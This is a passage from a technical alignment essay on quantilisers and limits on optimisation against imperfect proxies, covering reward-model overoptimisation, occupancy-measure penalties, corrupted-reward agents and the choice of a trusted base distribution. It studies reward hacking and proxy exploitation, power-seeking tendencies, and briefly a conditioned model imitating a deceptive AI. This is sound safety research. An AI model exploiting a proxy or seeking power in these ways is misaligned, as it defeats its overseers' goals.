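One objection to quantilisers is that they amount to maximisers with a short output. Choosing one item from a list of 1/q items takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

In a long, fixed list of random draws from D, an option from the top fraction q usually appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. A maximiser that can output slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits can therefore name one and score as well as the quantiliser. Conversely, if D favours options with short descriptions, the best option that fits in that many bits has a probability under D not far below q, so a slightly stricter quantiliser scores at least as well as the maximiser. If both arguments hold, quantilising adds nothing to the older idea of keeping an AI system safe by restricting its output, which researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

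The equivalence holds for the score but not for the hidden cost. A maximiser with one bit can choose between two of the hundred plans. If the two are fresh random draws from D each time, this is best-of-2, and the maximiser takes the bad plan about 2% of the time. If the two are fixed and one of them is the bad plan, it takes that plan every time and gets −9. The protection comes from drawing the plans at random rather than from keeping the maximiser's output short.

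The argument also depends on D giving more probability to shorter descriptions. "Build a powerful maximiser" is a short instruction, but hardly anyone follows it, so a D based on what people do would give it very little probability. The objection still partly holds, because a q of one in a million is very strong selection. If D produces a disaster once in a million draws, the quantiliser could pick that disaster every time.

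### How true utility rises and falls

Without a defensible k, the decision-maker has to measure true utility at several strengths. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for language models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, so its scores served as V. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of texts and used those as proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from D, they found that the gain in V fitted

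- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero gain at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

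Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve true utility and to damage it, so a KL limit tuned for one method doesn't suit the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on V as stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The larger of the two language models they tried gained less from selection, but its V peaked at almost the same KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved V at any strength of selection.

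These experiments leave out any difference between the labels and what people want, because the large reward model defines V. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the right strength depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the options' true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M options, of which a share p are possible answers to any one prompt, and it gives no information about the rest. At best, therefore, the data can identify the best of about 2pM options. Combining this with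 a limit of K on the KL gives

gain in V ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons allow K to increase by about 2.3 nats, or roughly a tenfold increase in n for best-of-n.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of V. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true utility, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The first two results were too close to show which logarithmic form was better, but the square-root form fit better in tests with larger proxies.

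Nobody knows p in practice, so the formula shows how K should grow but not what its starting value should be. The theorem also identifies the point where stronger selection stops helping, which need not be where it starts to do harm. In the proof, the proxy is the average of V given all the data, and stronger selection by such a proxy never lowers expected V, though with real proxies it can.

### Finding the peak

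Khalaf and colleagues turn the search for the best strength into an equation. Replace each score by its percentile under D, written as a number u between 0 and 1, and let v(u) be the average true utility of options at that percentile. Best-of-n has a density ratio of n × u^(n−1), so its expected true utility is the average of v(u) with those weights. At a peak, the derivative with respect to n is zero:

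∫ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

The *HedgeTune* algorithm takes a sample of options for which both U and V are known, estimates v and solves the equation for n. It does the same for best-of-Poisson, where the average number of draws doesn't have to be a whole number, so the strength of selection can vary smoothly.

HedgeTune also tunes *soft best-of-n*, which draws n options and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λu). At a peak, u and V have zero covariance among the options the rule picks, so she should stop when a higher score no longer goes with a higher true utility *among the options she is now selecting*. The same holds for the exponential tilt, because its expected V changes with b at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the tilt. For a quantiliser, lowering q helps as long as the options at the threshold are worth less than the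 average selected option.

Suppose scores are uniform and an option at percentile u has a hidden harm of 0.9 × u²⁰. The harm averages 0.043 across all options, but it is about 0.11 at the ninetieth percentile and 0.9 at the top.

| Rule | Average score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.500 | 0.457 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.833 | 0.653 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 0.240 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.29 | 0.854 | 0.707 |

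The equation gives n = 4.9, so best-of-5 is the best version of best-of-n. The quantiliser does better than even this tuned version, although its q = √(2k) depends only on k. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of its draws, and in this example the options with the highest scores do the most hidden harm.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true utility changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded true utility, which is too strong. Suppose V is 1 for options between the fiftieth and ninetieth percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim holds if v(u) itself changes direction at most once. Otherwise an algorithm that looks for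 a zero derivative may stop at a minor peak, or even at a low point, so she should plot the whole curve.

In one test, the proxy was wrong only for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 texts. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true utility than plain best-of-n. Other tests used small proxies trained on the choices of a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning again avoided the decline in true utility. Where the proxy conflicted with true utility throughout, the best setting was not to select.

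Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% of D about 63% of the time, but a random calibration sample of 200 options contains only about two from that range. She should therefore evaluate options that the stronger settings would pick. She should also measure the winning setting again on fresh options, because choosing the highest of several noisy measurements brings back the optimiser's curse.

### Separating caution from computation

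In best-of-n, one number determines both how many options the decision-maker looks at and how strongly she selects. Huang and colleagues show what this costs. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the proxy's average squared error under D is ε², and she wants to do nearly as well as some target lottery whose average density ratio is C. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

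C/n + ε√n.

C/n reflects the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the target, and ε√n reflects the errors that a larger search finds. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 100, where each term is 0.1. At n = 10,000, the draws almost certainly include something good, but the error term has reached 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, is the chi-squared rule described earlier, which uses β to set the caution and n only to set the amount of computation. Its shortfall is at most about

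ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

A large β keeps the rule too close to D, and a small one exposes it to the proxy's errors. The terms balance at β = ε/√C, or about 0.003 in this example, where each is about 0.03. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, here a few hundred, drawing more options can't make the rule do worse than this guarantee. In the school mathematics test where best-of-n became less accurate at large n, the pessimistic rule's accuracy kept rising with n. If she doesn't know ε and C, she needs true evaluations to choose β.

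Best-of-n is nearly as good if the target's density ratio never exceeds C, as with a quantiliser at q = 1/C. An n of about C × log(1/ε) is then enough, which is 46 in this example. A quantiliser also keeps q separate from the number of options, so she can fix q and draw as many options as her resources allow.

### One proxy that helps and one that harms

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows how much the best selection strength depends on where a proxy is wrong. It uses an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two proxies.

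| Output | Probability under D | True utility | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Imitation has a true utility of 0.3085 in both cases. The next table shows the true utility of best-of-n.

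| n | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 87 | 0.308 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.000 |

With proxy A, selection more than doubles true utility by n = 8, but the gain is gone by n = 87. With proxy B, even best-of-2 does harm. Limiting the distance from D would not help much here, because the output that proxy B overrates already makes up half of D.

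The mean hidden cost distinguishes the two proxies before any selection. It is −0.008 for proxy A, which slightly underrates outputs b and c, and 0.442 for proxy B. Suppose the decision-maker knows these means and the most that each proxy underrates any output, which is 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. With the earlier adjustment for hidden gains, q = 0.5 gives the best guarantee for proxy A, and the true utility is 0.617. For proxy B, the best guarantee comes from q = 0.995, which excludes only output e and is almost the same as imitation. She can estimate the mean hidden cost by evaluating ordinary draws from D, without trying any stronger selection, but she needs a separate justification for the limit on underrating.

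### Signs of over-selection

- *True utility falls on fresh evaluations while the score still rises.* This is the most direct sign, provided that the evaluations would reveal the harm.
- *Among the options she now selects, those with higher scores are no better.* Under a tilt or soft best-of-n, a negative covariance between score and true utility means that she has passed a peak.
- *The selected options share an odd feature that the proxy may be rewarding.* Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer longer answers and keeps preferring them after extra length has stopped helping.
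- *A small gain in score requires a large cut in q.* Halving q doubles k/q, so the stricter setting has a worse guarantee unless the average score rises by more than the old k/q.
- *The gap between the score and true utility widens.* This is only a warning, because ordinary noise also widens the gap while true utility is still improving.
- *The score levels off.* This sign usually comes too late. With proxy A, the average score rises from 0.78 at n = 8 to 0.94 at n = 87, while true utility falls from 0.680 to 0.308.

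## Applying a rule over many decisions

The guarantees so far cover a single draw, but a trader chooses every day and a robot may choose several times a second. How well the protection holds over many decisions depends mainly on whether the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each decision.

### Harms that add up

Suppose the decision-maker uses a quantiliser for each of T decisions, and the hidden cost of each decision depends only on the option she draws for it. The expected hidden cost is at most k/q per decision, so the expected total is at most T × k/q. The expected total for imitation can reach T × k, so quantilising multiplies the bound by 1/q however many decisions she makes. If she draws ten times from the hundred plans with q = 0.5, her expected total is 5.55, compared with 4.05 for imitation.

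The chance of at least one disaster still grows with the number of draws. She has a 2% chance of drawing the bad plan in one draw, but an 18% chance of drawing it at least once in ten. A rule with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per draw has a nearly 10% chance of at least one disaster over a thousand draws.

The argument also assumes that k holds at every step, whatever she did before. Selection can undermine that assumption by leading her into situations that D rarely reaches, where even ordinary choices may be dangerous.

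### Harms that depend on the pattern

Suppose a factory decides each day whether to service a pump, which breaks if it misses ten services in a row. Skipping a service saves money, so it has the higher score. Under D, the factory skips each day with an independent probability of 0.5, so the chance of a break over ten days is 1 in 1,024. A quantiliser that chooses each day with q = 0.5 skips every time, so the pump is certain to break.

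No single choice became more than twice as likely, but the ratios multiply across steps, so the density ratio of a whole sequence can reach (1/q)^T. With q = 0.5 and T = 10, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To keep the ratio at or below 10 over ten steps, q must be at least about 0.79 at each step. Over a thousand steps, it must be at least 0.998, which is almost imitation.

She could instead apply the quantiliser once, to whole ten-day plans. If she draws from the top tenth of plans by total score, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, whatever pattern causes the harm. The table compares the options when daily scores under D are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

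| Rule | Average total score | Highest density ratio of a ten-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.0 | 1 |
| Each day, q = 0.79 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Whole plans, q = 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Each day, q = 0.5 | 7.5 | 1,024 |

Whole-plan selection therefore achieves more than daily selection at the same cap. But if the harms are separate, the cap on sequences is stricter than necessary. The whole-plan rule makes no single day's option more than about 2.2 times as likely, and a daily quantiliser with that limit would score about 7.7.

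Ranking whole plans has other drawbacks. She has to score each plan to its end before she starts, which requires a good model of the world or records of complete runs. Carey's experiments used records, ranking whole recordings of games. The mean hidden cost must also be an average over complete plans, and a record of 1,000 days contains only a hundred separate ten-day plans. The protection stops at the end of each plan, so after two plans in a row with q = 0.1, the combined ratio can reach 100.

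If the results of actions are unpredictable, the decision-maker needs a *policy* instead of a fixed list of actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

### Everitt's quantilising agent

An agent can avoid compounding by drawing once and then staying with the result. Everitt and colleagues' agent, described earlier, does this by picking at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ. They measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets per step in the long run than a policy that knows the true rewards.

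When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two more familiar agents can have a regret of almost 1, the worst possible. One maximises the observed reward, and the other uses Bayes' rule to treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Both settle in the state with the highest estimated reward, and without further information neither can detect that its reward is wrong.

The quantilising agent first wanders at random until it has seen every state. If at most m of the n states have a wrong reward and at least (1 − δ) × n pass the threshold, its true reward averages at least δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ) × n)). The threshold given earlier, δ = 1 − √(m/n), makes this as high as possible, so

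regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

If one state in a thousand is wrong, the regret is at most about 0.06.

An agent's risk of ending up in a corrupted state depends on what it randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and ninety-nine lead to the same corrupted state. An agent that randomises over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupted state, while one that randomises over the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. Randomising over the highest-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because a thousand of them may all collect their reward from one corrupted state. In quantiliser terms, a uniform distribution over policies would then be a poor choice of D with a large k.

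Few real tasks let an agent stay in one good state forever. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent, which first finds policies that draw their reward from separate groups of states. It then picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its group, so a policy that relies on a single state is less likely to be chosen. The bound is weak when an agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewards, and the method needs too much data and computation to use directly.

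They tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9, a corrupted square with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and other squares worth 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and a "softmax" version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column gives the expected true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the qualifying squares.

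| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilising agent did far better than the others, especially with several goal squares. All three thresholds admit the same squares, so they should perform alike, but their results differed when there was only one goal square. This suggests that the agent in the experiment was not equally likely to draw each of them. Drawing once keeps the risk from compounding, but an agent that draws the corrupted square stays there. This concentrates the loss in the runs with a bad draw, so results varied widely between runs.

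### Occupancy measures

An agent that keeps moving needs a different description. A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy's *occupancy measure*, μ, is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[sum over t of γᵗ × 1(state s and action a at step t)].

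The last factor is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1.

A policy's average utility is the average of U(s, a) under its occupancy measure μ, so the policy acts like a lottery over state-action pairs. D has an occupancy measure too. If the hidden cost depends only on the state-action pair, is never negative and averages at most k under D, then a policy whose occupancy is never more than R times D's has an average cost of at most Rk. This bound also covers the pump if the state includes the number of missed services. "Ten missed services" is then a state that D almost never reaches, and the limit R applies to it directly.

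The essay *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a quantiliser for this setting, with repeated decisions whose costs are independent as a special case. The best policy needs to look only at the current state, not at how the agent got there. In a follow-up, Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to find it exactly. The policy maximises

expected utility − η × (highest ratio of its state occupancy to D's),

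where η plays the part of k. As with a single choice, the adversary does the most harm by putting the whole penalty on one state. The decision-maker can't just fill up from the top-scoring states, however, because an agent has to pass through some states to reach others.

Kosoy handles this with a *linear program* whose unknowns are the occupancies. One set of constraints makes the time in each state match the time flowing into it, and another rules out states that D never visits. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so in this sense quantilising is not much harder than maximising. But the method needs known transition probabilities and a manageable list of states. If the harm could depend on any pattern, each state would have to contain the whole history, and with only two options each day, the number of histories would double daily.

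### Small changes in actions

Penalising changes in a policy's *action* probabilities is easier than penalising changes in its occupancies, but it can miss large effects because small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment used by Laidlaw and colleagues, one policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin than D at each step. Its actions looked much like D's, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

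They also prove that for KL, chi-squared and similar penalties on average action divergence, however the penalty is scaled, there is a problem in which a policy can improve the penalised proxy while lowering true utility. The proof uses problems with four states. In one state, the agent can stay or move permanently to a worse state, to which the proxy wrongly assigns a higher utility. The proxy is right about the other two states, so it still correlates with true utility under D. Suppose γ = 0.99 and D leaves the better state with a probability of 1% per step. A policy that raises this to 2% has a KL divergence from D of only 0.004 nats at each step in that state, but it spends a third more time in the worse state.

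The proof fixes the penalty first and then lengthens the horizon until the penalty fails. A designer who knew the horizon could instead penalize the discounted sum of the KL over all steps, which is never smaller than the KL between the occupancy measures. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to a fixed penalty on the average KL per step, but not to every use of action probabilities.

When a language model writes one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because each option is a complete answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train models for long conversations and tool use.

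### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem turns a correlation under D into a limit on the damage from selection. Let r be the correlation between U and V over the states and actions that D visits, and put both on a common scale:

z_U = (U − E_D[U])/σ_U and z_V = (V − E_D[V])/σ_V.

Now consider the part of the proxy that true utility does not account for, e = z_U − r × z_V. Under D it averages zero, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for hidden costs then limits its average under any policy π:

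E_π[z_U] − r × E_π[z_V] ≤ √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared,

where chi-squared is the divergence of π's occupancy measure from D's. Rearranging gives

E_π[z_V] ≥ (E_π[z_U] − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))/r.

The left-hand side is the improvement in true utility over D, in standard deviations. Suppose a policy has a chi-squared of 1 and raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations. True utility must then rise by at least 0.40 if r is 0.9, but it could fall by 0.13 if r is 0.5.

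A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed improvement, despite the division by r, because a policy can raise z_U by at most √chi-squared. The guaranteed improvement is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √chi-squared. This factor is 0.63 when r is 0.9, 0.27 when r is 0.5, and 0.06 when r is 0.12.

That last value is the correlation in the hundred-plan example when the top plan hides a loss of 10. For a single choice, the occupancy measure is the lottery. This theorem guarantees 0.439 for the chi-squared rule that draws each plan in proportion to its score, and the rule achieves 0.472. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 achieves 0.555, but the theorem guarantees it only −0.65. So here too, the better rule depends on which kind of knowledge is available.

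She may find r easier to justify when the proxy is learned. If its mean squared error under D is at most ε times the variance of V, then r is at least 1 − ε.

Maximising the bound means maximising the proxy minus λ × √chi-squared, with λ = σ_U × √(1 − r²). Imitating D makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximises the bound never does worse than D, though it may not do better. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both U and V, yet the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also excludes any policy that visits states or takes actions outside D.

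### The five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tried these penalties in the traffic simulator described earlier and four other environments. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the glucose simulator, true utility measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts weight on the price of insulin. In the language model environment, the proxy is a small reward model and the true utility is a much larger one. In the grid environment, a robot waters tomatoes, but all of them look watered when it stands in a sprinkler.

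The table shows median true utility over five training runs, with each penalty at the best strength tried. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy penalties here use both states and actions.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
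| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on V | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancies mattered most for glucose, where action penalties gave no improvement over D and the occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on true utility. The same penalty achieved 84% of the corresponding gain in traffic but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

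The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. With occupancies, the difference between them was small for traffic and glucose and large only for the tomatoes, and there the summary understates KL's performance, which reached 7.32 at another strength in the full results. KL also gave the best pandemic result of all, −10.24, in a version that compares only the states visited, not the actions. The same version with chi-squared did badly in traffic, scoring −2.18, hardly better than D.

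For the language model, a separate AI judge preferred the chi-squared models' answers to those of D between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. The median for KL was close to this, but its results ranged from 12% to 54% because one run exploited the proxy.

These strengths scored best on V, which a decision-maker usually cannot measure so freely. Halving the best strength in traffic left the median for occupancy chi-squared at −1.35, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.06 to 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. A cautious user could set λ = σ_U, which satisfies the theorem for every positive correlation. At that strength, the penalty beat D in the traffic and tomato environments and roughly matched it in the pandemic simulator. For glucose, it gave −113.3, well below D's −72.6. The likely cause is imperfect training or an imperfect estimate of chi-squared,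 because a policy that exactly maximised the penalised proxy could not fall below D on the discounted utility that the theorem covers.

### Estimating the occupancy ratio

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a *discriminator*, a neural network trained to tell whether a state-action pair came from the current policy or from D. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy, and it subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy visits pairs with a high estimated ratio.

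The theorem requires the true chi-squared, and no proof bounds the estimate's error. The estimate is likely to be worst for states that D rarely visits, since the discriminator is trained on few examples of them. Taking the exponential of the discriminator's output then magnifies any error. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the deduction and discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimated chi-squared. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but once the deduction reaches the cap, a more extreme ratio does not increase it.

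Discarding the top 1% could also hide the kind of harm that chi-squared detects well. In an earlier example, a rule raised the chance of a harm from one in a million to one in a hundred, which gave a chi-squared of 100. Nearly all of that came from the 1% of cases with the harm, so a trimmed estimate could be close to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator with exact ratios in the glucose simulator and found it accurate, but good agreement on states the policy often visits is weak evidence that it is accurate on rare ones.

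## Choosing a base distribution that deserves trust

A cap on the density ratio limits how far a rule can move from D, so it protects the decision-maker only if D is fairly safe. Demski and Garrabrant find quantilisers appealing for this kind of protection but ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error.

### Three requirements that conflict

A base distribution has to meet three requirements before it deserves trust:

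- *Low mean hidden cost.* Options drawn from D do little harm that the proxy misses, so k is small.
- *Enough useful options.* D gives a reasonable total probability, p, to options good enough to be worth having.
- *Accurate sampling.* The decision-maker can draw from D itself, and not merely from something that resembles it.

A rule that always picks a useful option raises the total probability of those options from p to 1. At least one of them must then have a density ratio of 1/p or more, so the worst-case hidden cost is at least k/p. If useful options have a base rate of one in a million, selecting for them can raise the mean hidden cost a millionfold. A disaster that happens once in a billion draws from D could then happen once in a thousand selections.

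Suppose a useful option is worth v and every other option is worth nothing. If the base distribution D produces a useful option with probability p and has a mean hidden cost of k, a quantiliser with q = p guarantees an expected value of at least v − k/p. We can therefore compare base distributions by k/p, where lower is better. For example, members of the public might find a useful plan once in a million tries, with a k of 0.000001, and specialists once in a hundred tries, with a k of 0.00001. The specialists' mean hidden cost is ten times higher, but their k/p is 0.001 instead of 1. Mixing harmless, useless options into D doesn't help, because replacing half of D with doing nothing halves both k and p.

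A small p also makes accurate sampling much harder. Suppose a sampler works correctly 99.999% of the time and otherwise produces something that D never would. Its mistakes are then ten times as common as options with a base rate of one in a million. If the mistakes score highly, the top millionth of its output consists entirely of mistakes, and k does not limit the harm they do.

### Estimating the mean hidden cost

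The direct way to estimate k is to draw options from D, carry them out, and average the gap between score and true utility. The standard error after n draws is σ_c/√n, where σ_c is the standard deviation of that gap. If σ_c is 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes a hundred draws and one of 0.001 takes a million.

This works for common, moderate costs. A rare and very large cost will probably not appear in the sample, and the sample will then understate σ_c as well. But a harmless sample still gives an upper bound on the *rate* of harm. If each draw causes harm with probability h, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − h)ⁿ, or about exp(−hn). This chance falls to 5% when hn is about 3. After n harmless draws, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

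Selection can multiply that rate by 1/q.

| Harmless draws from D | Highest plausible rate under D | With q = 0.1 | With q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% | no limit |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Large samples are quick to collect in a computer game. Carey and a student volunteer produced the 3,835 Hopper recordings in about four hours, and if no recording in a set that size showed a particular harm, that harm's rate would be at most about 0.08%. Real decisions are slower, and showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million draws would require three million harmless ones, which would take more than 800 years at ten decisions a day.

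The value of k depends on how large each loss is as well as how often losses occur. If each loss is L, k could be as high as 3L/n after n harmless draws. After 3,000 harmless draws, that is 0.01 for a loss of 10, but 1,000 for a loss of a million. So no feasible sample can rule out a high k unless she can limit L some other way, such as through a contract or a fixed stake.

The calculation also assumes that she would have noticed the harm. If her checks catch only half of the cases, the limit on the rate doubles to 6/n. If a harm takes ten years to appear, the last ten years of the record are almost worthless as evidence about it. Some harms can't appear in the record at all. For example, the accounts of a firm still in business cannot include a plan that would have closed it.

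Demski and Garrabrant describe choosing an acceptable expected loss, r, and setting q = k/r. With 3,000 harmless draws and a loss of at most 10, k is at most 0.01, so an acceptable loss of 0.1 allows q = 0.1. They warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A record of only harmless draws doesn't show how low q can go before that happens.

### Six candidates

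| Base distribution | Mean hidden cost | Useful options | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human choices | low if people would have noticed harm | only what people have already done | exact, but from a finite record |
| Past practice in an organisation | calculable from total losses | few for a new kind of task | exact while conditions stay the same |
| A model trained to imitate people | unknown in new situations | somewhat more | easy, but from the model, not the people |
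| A pretrained language model | doubtful, since it imitates harmful text too | many | easy |
| Uniform distribution | high if most options are harmful | usually very few | exact if someone can list the options |
| Doing nothing | the cost of not acting | none | exact |

A low k is easiest to justify for recorded human choices, because competent people avoid many harms that nobody wrote into the score. But these choices are hard to reuse, since repeating an old decision makes sense only if the old situation has returned. A record from an easier period can also make a practice look safer than it is. For instance, a lender's past loans may have caused few losses only because house prices kept rising.

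A base distribution that contains only the option of doing nothing fails for a different reason. Every rule that stays within it returns that option.

Unlike a record, a model trained to imitate people can respond to new situations. One objection is that a perfect model of a particular person in a particular situation would predict a single choice with near certainty, so the variety a quantiliser needs would come mostly from the model's mistakes. A partial answer is to vary the model's starting thoughts, since people's choices depend a good deal on what happens to come to mind. The resulting plans would be ones the person might really have chosen. This answer seems right for open-ended planning but much less convincing for routine decisions.

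A pretrained language model learns to predict all kinds of text, including fraud and bad advice. Prompting it for a careful expert's work may lower the mean hidden cost, but it also creates a new D, so she needs a new estimate of k. GreaterWrong's index describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build one is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, but doubts that quantilising adds much. If the condition requires results far beyond what people achieve, the model may produce what it predicts an advanced AI system would write, and that system might be deceptive.

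### The uniform distribution

A uniform distribution favours whatever kind of option is most numerous, even though it looks neutral. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a result about this for quantilisers, using a finite set of outcomes with equal probability under D and two groups of those outcomes, A and B. Roughly, B contains n copies of A if there are n separate ways to swap the members of A with members of B.

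Any utility function can be turned into a set of versions by reassigning its values among the outcomes in every possible way. The versions that make the quantiliser more likely to end in B than in A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1, so B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of all versions.

The paper's example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The player survives in two endings and dies in one, so n is 2. In at least two-thirds of the versions, the quantiliser is at least as likely to survive as to die. If B contained 500 copies of A, the share would be at least 99.8%. The paper links this to power-seeking, because an agent that survives and gains resources can reach more outcomes.

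The same theorem covers best-of-n and satisficing, and even a rule that ignores utility and picks at random has the tendency. This suggests that much of the quantiliser's tendency comes from the uniform distribution. If harmful outcomes outnumber harmless ones 500 to 1, a uniform draw is harmful 99.8% of the time even before selection. The theorem is a good reason to reject a uniform D, but it doesn't contradict the k/q bound, and it doesn't apply to a D in which people's habits give outcomes very unequal probabilities. It also counts every version of a utility function equally, although designers don't choose goals by randomly reassigning values to outcomes.

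### Why an imitator is less trustworthy than the person it imitates

Penalizing distance from an imitator does not limit distance from the person it imitates. Let H be the behaviour of a trusted person, D a model that imitates it, and S the lottery that selection produces. Training the model makes KL(H‖D) small, and the penalty keeps KL(S‖D) small. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL(S‖H) can still be infinite. Suppose the imitator matches the person except that it gives a 1% probability to pressing a button the person never presses. KL(H‖D) is then only about 0.01. If selection simply follows D, KL(S‖D) is zero but KL(S‖H) is infinite.

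Such mistakes are reasonable in a new situation, because an imitator has no evidence about what the person would do and shouldn't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues prove how far an agent could exploit this if its base distribution were an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates on what the person does.

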